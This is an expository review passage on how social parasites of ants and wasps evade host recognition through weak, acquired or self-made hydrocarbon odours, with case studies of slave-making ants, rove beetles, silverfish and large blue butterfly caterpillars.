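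Workers could still detect a parasite with a weak odour if they judged the proportions of its compounds. Lorenzi (2013) altered the odour of colonies of the wasp *P. dominula* to imitate a takeover by another species. Workers were worst at telling nestmates from strangers in the nests whose odour had changed most. Lorenzi concluded that wasps compare proportions only within the range of concentrations normal for their species. If so, a wasp might be unable to judge the proportions of an unusually faint odour. However, the experiment changed the odour of whole nests and did not test how workers respond to an intruder with a weak odour.

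Parasites may also carry a normal amount of hydrocarbon but few of the compounds that hosts use for recognition. Martin, Takahashi and colleagues (2008) called this "chemical transparency" in *Is the social parasite Vespa dybowskii using chemical transparency*, a study of how the queen of this rare parasitic hornet gets tens or hundreds of host workers to accept her eggs. Hornets recognise one another by methyl-branched compounds, which make up 41% of the profile in the host, *Vespa simillima*, but less than 1% on the adults and eggs of *V. dybowskii*. The parasite's coat consists mostly of linear alkanes and alkenes.

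Larvae of the parasitic wasp *Polistes sulcifer* also have a larger share of linear alkanes than host larvae, and smaller shares of branched hydrocarbons and alkenes. Whether a compound is uninformative depends on the host. The alkenes that seem harmless on a hornet would be a disadvantage to a parasite of *Formica exsecta*, whose workers attack foreigners because of their alkenes.

Very long hydrocarbons might also help parasites escape notice, since these compounds evaporate less and are harder to smell. Lorenzi and d'Ettorre found little sign that parasites use this strategy. Most parasites on their list that differ from their hosts in chain length have shorter chains.

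A single parasite can combine these forms. Before she invades, a *P. atrimandibularis* female has both a reduced total amount of hydrocarbons and a small share of branched alkanes.

### Three slave-making ants and their hosts

Individual cases cannot show whether parasitism itself favours having little or no chemical signature. Isabelle Kleeberg, Florian Menzel and Susanne Foitzik therefore compared three North American slave-making ants, *Temnothorax americanus*, *T. duloticus* and *T. pilagens*, with their three host species from the same genus. Slave-making arose independently in these parasites, so any features they share are unlikely to come from a common slave-making ancestor. The three researchers published the analysis in 2017 as *The influence of slavemaking lifestyle, caste and sex on chemical profiles in Temnothorax ants*, and it also appears in full in Kleeberg's thesis.

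The team collected colonies in New York, Ohio, West Virginia and Michigan and kept them in the laboratory until new adults emerged. They froze the young ants three to five days later and extracted their hydrocarbons. The sample comprised 372 workers, virgin queens and males of comparable age, reared in similar conditions.

Enslaved workers groom and feed slave-making ants, so even a young slave-maker could have picked up host hydrocarbons. To control for this, the team removed other pupae from their colonies and obtained another 246 adults that emerged with no older ants present.

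None of the slave-making species closely resembled its hosts. The workers of all six species had the same 36 hydrocarbons, but in different proportions. The table gives the results for the ants that emerged in their own colonies.

| Measure | Slave-making workers compared with host workers | Virgin queens compared with host queens | Males compared with host males |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chain length | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter |
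| Share of linear alkanes | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Share of alkanes with one methyl branch | Lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Share of alkanes with two methyl branches | Lower | No clear difference | Lower |
| Share of nine suspected recognition compounds | Lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Total amount of hydrocarbon | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

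An earlier statistical study had linked the nine suspected compounds to nestmate recognition in one of the hosts, *T. longispinosus*. Slave-making workers, which raid host nests, had less of these compounds but as much total hydrocarbon as their hosts. Kleeberg therefore did not call them chemically insignificant in the original sense. They would qualify under the wider definition, which includes profiles poor in recognition cues. Kleeberg suggests that the linear alkanes dilute the informative compounds. Long linear alkanes pack tightly, so the shorter chains may keep the coat from becoming too stiff.

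The ants that emerged in isolation showed only some of these differences. Slave-making ants of all three castes still had more linear alkanes than hosts, so they had not simply acquired this difference from their nestmates. Slave-making workers still had fewer alkanes with two branches. But among workers, the differences in the nine suspected compounds and in alkanes with one branch were no longer significant, and slave-makers had longer chains than hosts instead of shorter ones.

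Isolation harms ants, and only about a third of the isolated slave-making pupae and 45% of the isolated host pupae emerged and survived until sampling. Isolation also raised the share of linear alkanes in every group. Only two of the isolated ants were *T. pilagens*, so the control provides little evidence about that species.

The virgin queens are a problem for the idea that these profiles evolved to help parasites enter host nests. A young slave-making queen has to invade a host colony alone, so she should need the protection at least as much as a worker does. Yet the virgin queens differed least from their hosts. A queen's profile may change after she mates, but this study didn't test that. Males had more linear alkanes even though they never enter host nests. Kleeberg thinks selection on the females changed the males as a side effect.

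Dry air can produce a similar pattern. *How ants acclimate* reports that two *Temnothorax* species kept in dry conditions developed more linear alkanes and fewer branched ones. Current humidity probably does not explain Kleeberg's results, because the slave-making ants and their hosts came from the same sites and emerged in the same laboratory. But since dry air can have this effect, a coat rich in linear alkanes is not in itself evidence of an adaptation to avoid recognition.

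Hosts often recognise and attack *T. americanus* and *T. duloticus*, even though both have the typical profile of a slave-making ant. *T. pilagens* often raids without much resistance, and in Kleeberg's tests its hosts were less aggressive towards it than towards the other two species. Kleeberg attributes this to camouflage. A reduced share of recognition cues might make attacks less frequent, but it does not prevent them.

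### What the host perceives

Von Beeren, Pohl and Witte (2012) criticized the wide definition of chemical insignificance in *On the Use of Adaptive Resemblance Terms in Chemical Ecology* and proposed classifying disguises by what the host perceives, as biologists already do for visual disguises.

| Term | What the host perceives | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical hiding | No odour from the parasite at all | Nothing |
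| Chemical crypsis | An odour that blends into the background | Nothing |
| Chemical masquerade | A separate object of no interest | Nothing |
| Chemical mimicry | Something of interest, such as a nestmate | Responds in a way that benefits the parasite |

The caterpillar of the moth *Biston robustum* is an example of crypsis. Its surface chemicals resemble those of the twigs it feeds on, and ants walking over the plant do not recognise it. When researchers moved caterpillars to a different kind of plant, the ants attacked them. A parasite that is hiding, by contrast, should go unnoticed against any background, because the ants receive no odour from it.

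Under this scheme, a parasite with a faint odour is hiding if workers cannot smell it. If they smell it and treat it as a callow, von Beeren and colleagues call it a mimic, because workers take an interest in callows and help them. The researchers would probably also class *V. dybowskii* as a mimic, because host workers must perceive its brood as brood to rear it. They find the term "insignificance" confusing because some authors use it for undetectable odours and others for weak but detectable ones.

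Lorenzi and d'Ettorre reply that an animal can hide by resembling something else, and that the established term is easier to clarify than to replace. They group the three forms together because they all help a parasite enter a nest without being recognised. The term had stayed in use; the 2016 review *Cuticular Lipids as a Cross-Talk among Ants, Plants and Butterflies* applies "chemical insignificance" to parasites that reduce their surface compounds.

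The wide definition is convenient because measuring how much hydrocarbon a parasite carries is far easier than finding out what an ant perceives. But it can hide a difference in how parasites succeed. If workers cannot detect a parasite's scent, they could catch it by smell only if their antennae became more sensitive. If they mistake it for a callow, greater sensitivity might not help, but they could check for another sign of youth, such as a young ant's paler body.

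Workers' behavior can help separate the possibilities. Workers that carry or groom a parasite as they would a callow have evidently detected it. Workers that walk past it may have failed to smell it, or may have smelled it and taken no interest. The same problem arises with visual camouflage. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* notes how hard it is to show whether a predator mistakes a cuttlefish for a rock or fails to see it against the rocks.

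### Attacks on parasites with little odour

Hosts regularly attack invading *Polyergus* queens and *Polistes atrimandibularis* females, even though these parasites have little odour. Lorenzi and d'Ettorre suggest that hosts may see or feel an intruder that they can barely smell. Wasps use sight when they interact with nestmates, and a worker that touches an odourless, insect-shaped object might react to its shape.

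The cuckoo wasp *Hedychrum rutilans* provides some evidence for this explanation. It lays its eggs on the paralysed honeybees that another wasp, the European beewolf, stores for its young. Field observations in *A cuckoo in wolves' clothing?* suggest that beewolves attack the parasite in front of the nest, probably after seeing it. In the dark burrow they seem not to notice it even when they meet it. *H. rutilans* has a thin coat, but it also partly mimics the beewolf's blend, so either could explain why it goes unnoticed there.

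A thin coat of hydrocarbons can also be irrelevant to a parasite's success. The small hive beetle, *Aethina tumida*, lives in honeybee colonies. *Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profile of Parasitic Beetles* (Papach, Cappa and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 3.3 micrograms of hydrocarbons on a beetle and 48.4 on a worker bee, based on insects collected from five hives in Alabama. The beetle's smaller size, about half that of a bee, accounts for only part of the difference.

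A statistical model using only chemical profiles could assign 68% of the bees to the right hive, but only 15% of the beetles. Guessing at random among five hives would give about 20%, so the beetles had no detectable colony odour. Bees still attack them, so the chemistry alone could easily have led to the wrong conclusion that chemical insignificance protects them. A beetle under attack tucks in its head, presses its legs and antennae against its body and keeps still, and bees get hold of an antenna in fewer than 1% of attacks. Papach and colleagues credit the beetle's hard shell and defensive behaviour for its survival.

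### Do hosts carry unusually much?

A parasite's coat is "reduced" only by comparison with something else, usually its host. The cockroaches that live with leaf-cutting ants carry less hydrocarbon than *Acromyrmex* hosts but not less than *Atta* hosts. Perhaps some parasites carry an ordinary amount, enough to keep them from drying out, and their hosts carry extra for recognition. Lorenzi and d'Ettorre call this the "host chemical over-significance" hypothesis and reject it for three reasons:

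- Hydrocarbons are probably costly to make, so hosts would be unlikely to produce far more than they need.
- The hypothesis does not easily explain *Polyergus rufescens* queens, which have virtually none, while chemical insignificance treats the three *Polyergus* species as more and less extreme versions of one strategy.
- Ant hydrocarbons appear to have evolved gradually.

The argument that extra hydrocarbons take too many resources to make is weak, because a colony might well make them if they helped it keep out parasites. There is some evidence that social insects do this. In one experiment, residents increased their hydrocarbons after researchers introduced strangers, possibly to strengthen the colony's odour. Kleeberg found that *Temnothorax* workers carry more hydrocarbon than queens or males, although workers are usually smaller. Workers meet strangers more often, but they also spend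 more time outside, where they need more waterproofing, so recognition may not be the reason.

The *Polyergus* argument is stronger because a queen with only traces of hydrocarbons has unusually little by any standard, but it applies to one species. For a parasite with 20% or 50% of its host's amount, the host could have gained hydrocarbons, the parasite could have lost them, or both. Comparing each pair with closely related species that are neither hosts nor parasites would help to distinguish these possibilities.

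### The cost in water

If a parasite has less hydrocarbon than it needs, it should lose water faster than its host. Most parasites keep some, perhaps because they cannot survive without it. They could compensate by having more linear alkanes, which waterproof best. Linear alkanes also reveal little, so either property could explain why so many parasites have profiles rich in them. A thicker cuticle might also reduce water loss.

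The total amount of hydrocarbon does not reliably predict water loss. *Cataglyphis* ants, which forage in hot deserts, have about a quarter as much hydrocarbon as *Myrmica* ants from cool, humid forests, yet lose less water through transpiration. Their hydrocarbons include fewer alkenes and more saturated compounds. A parasite with a thin coat might therefore be better protected against water loss than it appears.

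Any disadvantage of a thin chemical coating should be easiest to detect in a parasite that keeps one in a hot, exposed nest. *P. atrimandibularis* stays thinly coated throughout the summer, even as its blend comes to resemble its host's. The host, *P. biglumis*, builds open combs on rocks in mountain meadows, where the temperature at the nest can range from 5 °C to above 40 °C. The two species are closely related, similar in size and exposed to the same weather.

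Lorenzi (2021), in *Chemically Insignificant Social Parasites Exhibit More Anti-Dehydration Behaviors than Their Hosts*, tested whether the parasites behave in ways that save water. The study used 89 hours of video of 45 parasitised colonies, filmed on sunny days in 2006 and 2007 in the French Alps and the Italian Apennines. In each colony, Lorenzi compared the parasite with the host foundress living beside her.

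The parasites were less active than the foundresses and spent more of their time at the nest. When they rested there, they spent less time on the sunny front of the comb and more in the shade behind it. Parasites seldom exchanged liquid food with other wasps, and they received it from foundresses more often than they gave it to them. The results were similar in both populations, which lie more than 600 kilometres apart.

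Rank could also explain most of this behaviour. A parasite takes over the top rank in the colony, and dominant wasps generally move little, forage little and receive more food than they give. Rank does not so easily explain why the parasites rested in the shade behind the comb, because dominant wasps usually rest on the front. Their use of shade is therefore the strongest evidence that they were avoiding water loss, though it might also have kept them away from host workers.

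*P. atrimandibularis* females already have little hydrocarbon before they invade, which suggests that the small amount does not simply result from life on the host's nest. Life on the nest might otherwise explain it, because wasps that stay on the nest tend to have less hydrocarbon than those that work outside.

Lorenzi did not measure how much water the wasps lost and describes the evidence as correlational. Exposing parasites and hosts to dry heat would give more direct evidence, but these parasites are so rare that the experiment could endanger their populations.

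## Taking the odour from the host

Young *Polyergus* queens enter a host nest with almost no hydrocarbons but later carry a blend like their host's. In *Chemical disguise by the queen of the slave-making ant Polyergus rufescens*, Errard and D'Ettorre (1998) found that this blend resembles that of the host queen the parasite has replaced, but they did not know how the parasite had acquired it.

The queens might have begun to make the host's compounds, or they might have acquired them from the ants around them, which is called acquired mimicry. Taking the compounds gives a parasite the current odour of the colony it lives in. A colony's odour changes with diet, nest material and season, and a parasite that makes its own compounds would struggle to match these changes. But a parasite can take an odour only by staying close to insects that could kill it, and it may lose the odour when it leaves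 them.

### The attack on the host queen

*Host queen killing by a slave-maker ant queen* (Johnson, Topoff and colleagues, 2002) describes how a related species, *Polyergus breviceps*, takes over colonies of *Formica gnava* in the mountains of Arizona. A young queen often mates while running beside her nestmates on a raid, which she apparently uses to find a *Formica* nest. By the time she arrives, the raiders are leaving with the brood. When she enters, the resident workers attack her until a secretion from one of her glands repels or calms them. She then finds their queen and kills her.

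In the laboratory, *P. breviceps* queens began attacking established *F. gnava* queens after half a minute on average and continued for about 19 minutes. In a nest, the host workers start grooming the invader almost as soon as she stops.

Some evidence suggests that an invading *Polyergus* queen takes her odour from the host queen she kills. Host workers adopt a *Polyergus* queen more readily if she has killed a queen of their own species than if she has attacked a queen of another *Formica* species, or no queen at all. The victim's species should make no difference if killing only removed a rival. Workers also tend to kill a *Polyergus* queen if experimenters keep her from killing a host queen. Chemical work from 2001 supports a transfer of odour during the attack, and *Genetic and chemical divergence among host races of a socially parasitic ant* describes this transfer as the way *Polyergus*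 queens gain acceptance. The workers' grooming could then add more of the colony's odour.

In tests by Johnson and colleagues, *P. breviceps* queens attacked all 15 established *F. gnava* queens but none of 20 newly mated ones, even though the two groups had very similar hydrocarbons. Adding eggs, larvae, pupae and young workers from other colonies made no difference. The team kept testing the young *F. gnava* queens as they raised their own broods. The first attacks came 204 days after mating, when the four surviving *P. breviceps* queens attacked all four *F. gnava* queens they met.

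A newly mated queen could presumably supply much the same hydrocarbons as an older one, but she has no workers to take over. Natural selection should therefore favour *Polyergus* queens that leave her alone. Johnson and colleagues did not identify the cue that distinguishes an established queen, though it does not seem to be her hydrocarbons or her brood.

### How the queen's daughters fit in

The *Polyergus* queen's daughters grow up in the mixed colony, where host workers feed and groom them. In 2002, Patrizia D'Ettorre and co-workers raised *P. rufescens* workers with several host species. They found that the odour blend these workers produce on their own resembles that of the species *P. rufescens* most often enslaves, according to *Discriminatory abilities of facultative slave-making ants and their slaves*. A young *Polyergus* worker therefore starts out smelling similar to her usual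 host, and contact with the colony could bring her odour closer still.

Contact with hosts may also change the hydrocarbons a parasite makes. *Plasticity of the cuticular hydrocarbon profile of the slave-making ant Polyergus rufescens* (1997) reports that the ants' profile depends on their social environment. In *Regulation of cuticular and postpharyngeal hydrocarbons in the slave-making ant Polyergus rufescens* (2004), Bonavita-Cougourdan, Provost and colleagues compared ants reared alone with ants reared among *Formica rufibarbis* slaves. They concluded that close contact with the slaves tending them affects the ants' own hydrocarbon synthesis. A parasite's resemblance to its host can therefore depend on contact even if the parasite makes some of the compounds itself.

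The match is imperfect, and chemists can still detect differences in odour between slave-makers and slaves from the same colony. *Discriminatory abilities of facultative slave-making ants and their slaves* suggests that ants may have trouble learning several very different odours accurately, which would favour similar odours in species that often live together. The match may therefore not have evolved as a disguise.

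### Three tests for the origin of an odour

Researchers have three main ways to find out whether a parasite took its odour or made it.

One way to test whether a parasite takes its odour from its host is to label a compound and track it. Chemists can replace the hydrogen in a hydrocarbon with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The labelled molecule behaves almost like the ordinary one, but a mass spectrometer can tell them apart. Researchers coat the hosts with it, house them with the parasites, and later measure how much has reached the parasites. This shows directly that compounds move from host to parasite, but not what share of the parasite's natural coat comes from the host.

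Another test compares carbon isotopes. About 1% of carbon atoms are carbon-13, which is slightly heavier than the common carbon-12. The exact ratio in an animal's hydrocarbons depends partly on its diet. Chemists express it as a difference from a standard, in parts per thousand:

δ¹³C = (*R*(sample) / *R*(standard) − 1) × 1000

Here *R* is the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12. A sample whose ratio is 2.5% below the standard has a value of −25. If the same hydrocarbon has clearly different values on host and parasite, each species probably made its own. If the values match, the compound probably came from one source, though two species with the same diet might also produce similar values. A match also doesn't show which species supplied the other.

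The third test is to isolate the parasite from its host. A stolen odour should fade, then return when contact resumes. However, a parasite that makes host-like compounds itself might also stop making them when no host is around. Von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues (2011), in *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies*, note that *Maculinea rebeli* caterpillars can do this. Earlier researchers found that a beetle and a cricket lose their hosts' compounds in isolation, but could not rule out that the insects had simply stopped making them. Isolation is therefore most convincing alongside one of the other tests.

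### A silverfish that rubs against young ants

Von Beeren and colleagues used both labelling and isolation to study *Malayatelura ponerophila*, a silverfish that steals food from the Southeast Asian army ant *Leptogenys distinguenda*. The silverfish often rubs against the ants, especially callows, which are slow and not very aggressive.

The team coated 60 callows with a labelled hydrocarbon and put them in a nest with 100 untreated workers, some brood, 21 silverfish and 10 isopods. The isopods had no close contact with the ants, so the team used them to check whether the compound spread through the soil. After three days, the silverfish carried a median of 45 nanograms per square millimetre of body surface, nearly as much as the callows (46) and about four times as much as the other workers (11). The typical isopod had none, although isopods that the team coated directly held the compound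 well.

The team kept silverfish away from ants for six or nine days. Their hydrocarbons fell from a median of 55 nanograms per square millimetre to 11 after six days and 14 after nine; the figure for workers was 106. In the colonies where the team could make the comparison, the isolated silverfish also resembled their hosts less. Five of the 58 animals isolated for nine days had no detectable hydrocarbons. The team found no hydrocarbon specific to the silverfish.

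The researchers put silverfish one at a time into a nest with 200 worker ants from the same colony and recorded up to 50 encounters. Workers chased and snapped at isolated silverfish more often than at those that had stayed with the colony. They seized 26% of the silverfish isolated for six days and 20% of those isolated for nine, but only 4% of the others.

Isolation might have provoked the attacks by weakening the silverfish or giving them a new smell, so the team isolated another group for six days and then gave some of them a day with 50 callows. These silverfish regained much of their chemical resemblance to the ants, and workers attacked them less than they attacked silverfish that had no such contact. Isolated ants kept their hydrocarbons, and their nestmates still accepted them. These controls make it likely that losing the host's odour caused the attacks.

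The experiment also bears on chemical insignificance, because having little odour did not protect the isolated silverfish. They had little more than a tenth of the workers' concentration of hydrocarbons, yet they got more attention from the ants. Their blend had also changed, however, and von Beeren and colleagues could not separate the effects of a weaker odour, different proportions and missing compounds. Workers that judge proportions could have reacted to the altered blend.

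A silverfish that fails to find callows can keep losing its odour, because the more it loses, the harder it becomes to approach the ants and replace it. About 75% of the isolated silverfish still survived the observation period, helped by quick movements and perhaps by a smooth, drop-shaped body that is hard to grip.

### Three beetles and one ant

The velvety tree ant, *Liometopum occidentale*, lives in southern California in colonies of around a million workers. Three species of rove beetle exploit it. Their last common ancestor lived about 89 million years ago and probably had no association with ants. In *Symbiotic entrenchment through ecological Catch-22*, Naragon, Viliunas and colleagues (2026) studied how each species came to smell like the ant. They concentrated on *Sceptobius lativentris*, which copies the ant's odour most accurately, and *Platyusa sonomae*, which copies it least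 accurately.

| | *Platyusa* | *Sceptobius* |
|---|---|---|
| Where it lives | Mostly at nest entrances and on trails | Inside the nest |
| Food | Adult ants | Ant eggs and larvae, and food from workers' mouths |
| Time in contact with an ant in the laboratory | Less than 5% | More than 30% |
| Match with the colony's blend | Approximate, with a few extra alkenes | As close as that of the ants themselves |
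| Carbon isotopes in shared hydrocarbons | About 5 parts per thousand from the ants' value | Same as the ants' |
| Labelled hydrocarbon taken from ants | Negligible | Substantial |

*Platyusa* makes its own approximate copy of the ants' odour. Naragon and colleagues reared it without ants on a diet of dead fruit flies, and it developed nearly the same blend. When they blocked the gene for an enzyme that completes hydrocarbon synthesis, all its hydrocarbons declined. The copy cannot closely match any particular colony's odour, but *Platyusa* keeps its encounters short and offers workers a secretion from the tip of its abdomen. The team has not yet tested how much the ant-like odour helps.

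*Sceptobius* takes its odour by grooming ants. It climbs onto a worker's back, holds her antennae in its jaws, and repeatedly scrapes its feet over her body and its own. Its feet have dense bristles that free-living relatives lack, and these probably help it carry the ants' wax. Labelled hydrocarbons applied to ants appeared on *Sceptobius* within 24 hours.

The isotope results also suggest that *Sceptobius* takes its hydrocarbons from the ants. All five hydrocarbons measured on the beetle had the same carbon isotope values as on the ants. *Sceptobius* gets its food from the colony, but a shared diet is unlikely to explain the match, because *Platyusa* eats the ants and its values still differ from theirs. Ants outnumber the beetles in a nest by between 100 and 1,000 to one, so the hydrocarbons are far more likely to pass from ants to beetles than the other way.

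The third beetle, *Liometoxenus newtonarum*, crawls under workers and rubs its back against them. It may get some of its hydrocarbons that way, but it has a few that the ants lack, so it probably makes some itself.

### How Sceptobius switches off its own odour

The beetle *Sceptobius* takes all its hydrocarbons from ants, but Naragon and colleagues found that it still has a complete set of working genes for making them and uses these genes early in life.

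The female lays very large eggs in damp soil at the nest entrance. The larvae live off the egg's reserves without feeding, and pupate in the same soil. Adults emerge after about two weeks and have to find an ant to groom. Until they do, they need some protection against drying out, as do the pupae and older larvae.

The team reared beetles in soil without ants to find out which hydrocarbons the beetles make themselves. A newly emerged adult has 31 hydrocarbons, nearly all of which also occur on the ants. A beetle that lives in the nest has 73, and about ten times as much hydrocarbon in total. The blend on newly emerged adults did not depend on which colony they came from, so it cannot be a copy of a particular colony's odour.

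The beetle then shuts down production. The genes involved remain intact, but the cells that should use them largely stop doing so. Activity of the gene for the final enzyme is highest when the adult emerges, falls to about 30% of that level within three days, and later drops to the barely detectable level found in beetles that live in the nest. Genes for earlier steps follow the same course.

The beetle's own hydrocarbons would spoil the blend it takes from the ants. The researchers first showed this by calculation. They added the average blend of a newly emerged beetle to the profiles of beetles from the nest, and most of the combined profiles fell outside the range found on ants.

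To test how ants react to such a mismatch, the team used the fact that *Sceptobius* also grooms *Platyusa*, mistaking it for the ant because the two smell roughly alike. They shut individual *Sceptobius* in small vials with seven or eight *Platyusa* for two hours, and kept others in empty vials as controls. The odour of the beetles kept with *Platyusa* shifted about as far from the ants' blend as the calculation had predicted for beetles that kept making their own hydrocarbons.

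Each beetle then spent five minutes with three ants from its own colony. The researchers scored aggression by giving one point for each threat with open mandibles and two for each bite, then dividing the total points by the sum of those points and the number of peaceful contacts. Ants repeatedly attacked beetles with a spoiled blend, even though the beetles came from their own nest.

The experiment is good evidence that a mismatch of this size is dangerous. It is less direct evidence about the beetle's own hydrocarbons, because the mismatch came from another species, which may also have passed on other substances. Naragon and colleagues also describe the silenced beetle as a "chemical blank slate" that escapes detection, but their trials compared matched beetles with mismatched ones and did not test whether ants ignore a beetle with almost no hydrocarbons. The main argument for silencing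 is therefore that it keeps the beetle's own hydrocarbons from mixing with those it later takes from the ants.

### Survival away from the ants

Isolated *Sceptobius* died within 12 to 72 hours, even in a damp container, while those kept with ants survived long term. Shortly before death, the isolated beetles had almost no hydrocarbons left. What remained still resembled the ants' blend rather than the one young beetles make, so the beetles had not resumed making their own. Naragon and colleagues call the silencing of hydrocarbon production irreversible, but they showed only that beetles do not reverse it in the few days they can live alone.

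To find out how much the missing hydrocarbons contribute to these deaths, the team compared *Sceptobius* with *Dalotia coriaria*, a free-living rove beetle, in dry air.

| Beetle and treatment | Time until half had died |
|---|---|
| Normal *Dalotia*, dry air | About 28 hours |
| *Dalotia* with hydrocarbon production blocked, dry air | About 5 hours |
| *Sceptobius* with a full coat from ants, then isolated in dry air | Within 12 hours |

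Coating the blocked *Dalotia* with ant hydrocarbons let them live somewhat longer, and extra ant hydrocarbons did the same for *Sceptobius*. Moist air roughly doubled the survival time of *Sceptobius*. These results suggest that water loss is a major cause of death. It may not be the only one, since isolated beetles soon die even in moist air. They could depend on the ants in other ways that nobody has identified.

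*Sceptobius* has to keep grooming its host because the chemical coating it takes from it disappears quickly. Without a fresh supply, the beetle loses both its disguise and its protection against drying out.

### Why neither trait can disappear alone

Many parasites never return to a free life, which biologists often attribute to the organs and genes they have lost. Naragon and colleagues propose that in *Sceptobius* two traits prevent each other from being lost. Adults silence their hydrocarbon production, and they have a strong attraction to ants that leads to grooming.

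| | Drawn to ants | Not drawn to ants |
|---|---|---|
| **Production silenced** | Takes a full coat from ants and passes as a nestmate: today's *Sceptobius* | Has no source of hydrocarbons and dries out |
| **Production active** | Mixes its own compounds with the ants' and provokes attack | Waterproofs itself and avoids ants: the free-living ancestor |

If a mutation restored hydrocarbon production in a *Sceptobius* adult, the beetle would no longer need ants for waterproofing but would still be drawn to them. It would climb onto workers while carrying a hydrocarbon blend that doesn't match theirs, and they would attack it. Natural selection would therefore remove the mutation.

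Suppose a different mutation removes the beetle's attraction to ants. The beetle avoids attack but still makes no hydrocarbons. Those it took from the ants wear off and it dies within days, so this mutation disappears too.

A beetle could escape only if it acquired both changes at about the same time, because each is harmful alone. If, for illustration, each change occurred independently in one beetle in a million, both would occur together in one in a trillion. Geneticists use the term reciprocal sign epistasis for two changes that are each harmful alone but beneficial together.

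*Platyusa*, by contrast, makes its own hydrocarbons throughout its life, which keep it waterproof whether or not ants are near. If it lost its attraction to ants, its ant-like odour would do it no harm, so its descendants could in principle return to living without ants.

If each trait is harmful without the other, it is hard to see how *Sceptobius* acquired both. Naragon and colleagues suggest a gradual route, using the other two beetles as models of the intermediate stages. In their account, an ancestor like *Platyusa* first lived near ants with a rough copy of their odour. Its descendants, like *Liometoxenus*, came into closer contact with the ants and got part of their coat from them, but still made some of it themselves. Once the ants supplied enough, a mutation that stopped adults making their own would have done no harm and could have spread.

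This route may be reversible, however. *Liometoxenus* rubs against workers while still making some of its own hydrocarbons, so that combination isn't always fatal. It may survive because a gland on its back gives off a vapour that seems to intoxicate the ants. *Sceptobius* has lost this gland. Naragon and colleagues think such losses followed the beetles' dependence on ants rather than causing it. But if the gland lets a beetle survive the intermediate stage, losing it could have helped to prevent a reversal.

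Several other lineages of rove beetle live closely with ants through grooming, and biologists know of none that returned to living without ants, which fits the idea of a trap. The experiments show what would probably happen to a *Sceptobius* that lost one of the traits today, but not the order in which its ancestors acquired them.

### Why the beetle keeps to one host

In nature, the beetle *S. lativentris* occurs only with the ant *L. occidentale*. In *Enforced specificity of an entrenched symbiosis*, Wagner, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is because the beetle recognises and prefers that ant's odour, and found that it showed no preference.

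The researchers first established that hydrocarbons trigger the grooming. In two-hour trials in the dark, the beetles groomed live and dead host workers but ignored bugs of a similar size. They also ignored dead ants after the researchers washed off the surface chemicals with hexane. They did groom *Platyusa* and *Liometoxenus*, which are beetles with hydrocarbons similar to those of the ants.

The team then offered the beetles other ants. With *Liometopum luctuosum*, a close relative of the host, beetles typically spent more than half the trial grooming. They also groomed harvester ants and a *Formica* species, whose ancestors separated from the host's about 95 to 100 million years ago, but for less of the trial. Within 24 hours of meeting *L. luctuosum*, a beetle had almost exactly that ant's blend, and beetles could live for a long time in its colonies. Given a choice between a living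 host worker and a living *L. luctuosum* worker, beetles slightly favoured the host. They had no preference when the ants were dead, so the difference probably came from how the living ants behaved.

The beetles could groom these other ants only because the researchers had hindered the ants' mandibles. The odour that protects a beetle among its hosts is foreign to the more distantly related ants, which killed most beetles within half an hour when their mandibles were free.

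Wagner and colleagues built a computer model to test whether such dangers could keep the beetle with one host even if it had no preference. In the model, beetles wander between colonies, lose hydrocarbons while away from ants, and risk attack when they meet a species with a different odour. Beetles changed hosts only when another colony was close by and its ants smelled similar to the old host. Otherwise they dried out on the way or died in an attack.

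Experiments with live insects gave similar results. The team connected two *L. occidentale* colonies by a maze about four metres long that beetles could enter but ants could not. None of 12 beetles reached the other colony, although they typically walked more than 100 metres, and most died less than a metre from where they had started. In the wild, beetles can travel further by following the scent trails of foraging ants, where they can groom workers along the way, but those trails mostly lead to other nests of the same ant species.

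In a second arena, beetles could mix freely with both their hosts and another ant species. Distantly related ants killed all the beetles within hours, but most beetles survived among *L. luctuosum*. In one trial, 250 *L. luctuosum* killed all 20 host ants, but every beetle survived by taking on the *L. luctuosum* odour.

In the San Bernardino Mountains, the two *Liometopum* species nest within tens of metres of each other. Wagner and colleagues found many beetles there with *L. occidentale* but none with *L. luctuosum*. They think the barriers have so far kept the beetle from switching hosts, but that it still could. They also can't rule out that some untested cue, such as the smell of the nest, draws beetles to their usual host, or that the beetle couldn't complete its life cycle with another ant.

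Under this model, a beetle could also, in rare cases, move to ants with a very different odour. A beetle that has been away from its hosts for some time has lost most of the odour it took from them. If it still has enough hydrocarbon to stay alive, but too little for the new ants to detect, it might reach one of them and start grooming before they attack. It is unknown whether any amount of hydrocarbon meets both conditions. The isolated silverfish had also lost most of their hydrocarbons, and their own hosts still noticed them.

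## Making the host's odour: the caterpillars of large blue butterflies

The beetle *Sceptobius* could take on the odour of a second ant species within a day, because it gets its hydrocarbons by grooming ants. A parasite that makes its host's compounds itself is partly disguised before it meets an ant, but the disguise works only on ants with a similar odour. The best-studied examples are the caterpillars of large blue butterflies (*Maculinea*), which live in the nests of red ants (*Myrmica*).

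### From the plant to the nest

In early summer, a female *Maculinea rebeli* lays her eggs on the cross gentian, a grassland plant. The caterpillars hatch within days, feed on the flowers for about two weeks and moult three times. Each then drops to the ground, at less than 2% of its final weight, and waits. The first *Myrmica* worker to find it carries it to the nest and puts it among the brood. The caterpillar stays there for 11 months or, in some populations, as long as 23. It then pupates in the upper chambers of the nest, and the adult butterfly leaves unharmed through the ants' galleries.

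Foragers of any *Myrmica* species will pick up a caterpillar, and many caterpillars end up with ants that will not rear them. In the southern French Alps and the Spanish Pyrenees, *Myrmica schencki* takes in only 10 to 40% of the caterpillars, but more than 95% of the adult butterflies emerge from its nests (Elmes, Wardlaw and colleagues, 2004, *Food stress causes differential survival of socially parasitic caterpillars of Maculinea rebeli*).

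Large blue caterpillars feed in two ways once they are inside an ant nest. Those of predatory species, such as *Maculinea arion*, live in chambers at the edge of the nest and occasionally enter the brood chambers to gorge on ant larvae. Caterpillars of *Maculinea rebeli* and *Maculinea alcon* are called cuckoos because they stay among the brood and the nurse workers feed them, mostly on regurgitated food. However, a newly arrived cuckoo caterpillar will also eat ant larvae if the ants neglect it.

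A cuckoo caterpillar should benefit more than a predatory one from a close match to the host's odour. The predatory caterpillar only needs the workers to leave it alone, while the cuckoo caterpillar needs them to feed it when they could be feeding their own larvae.

### A simple odour, then a closer one

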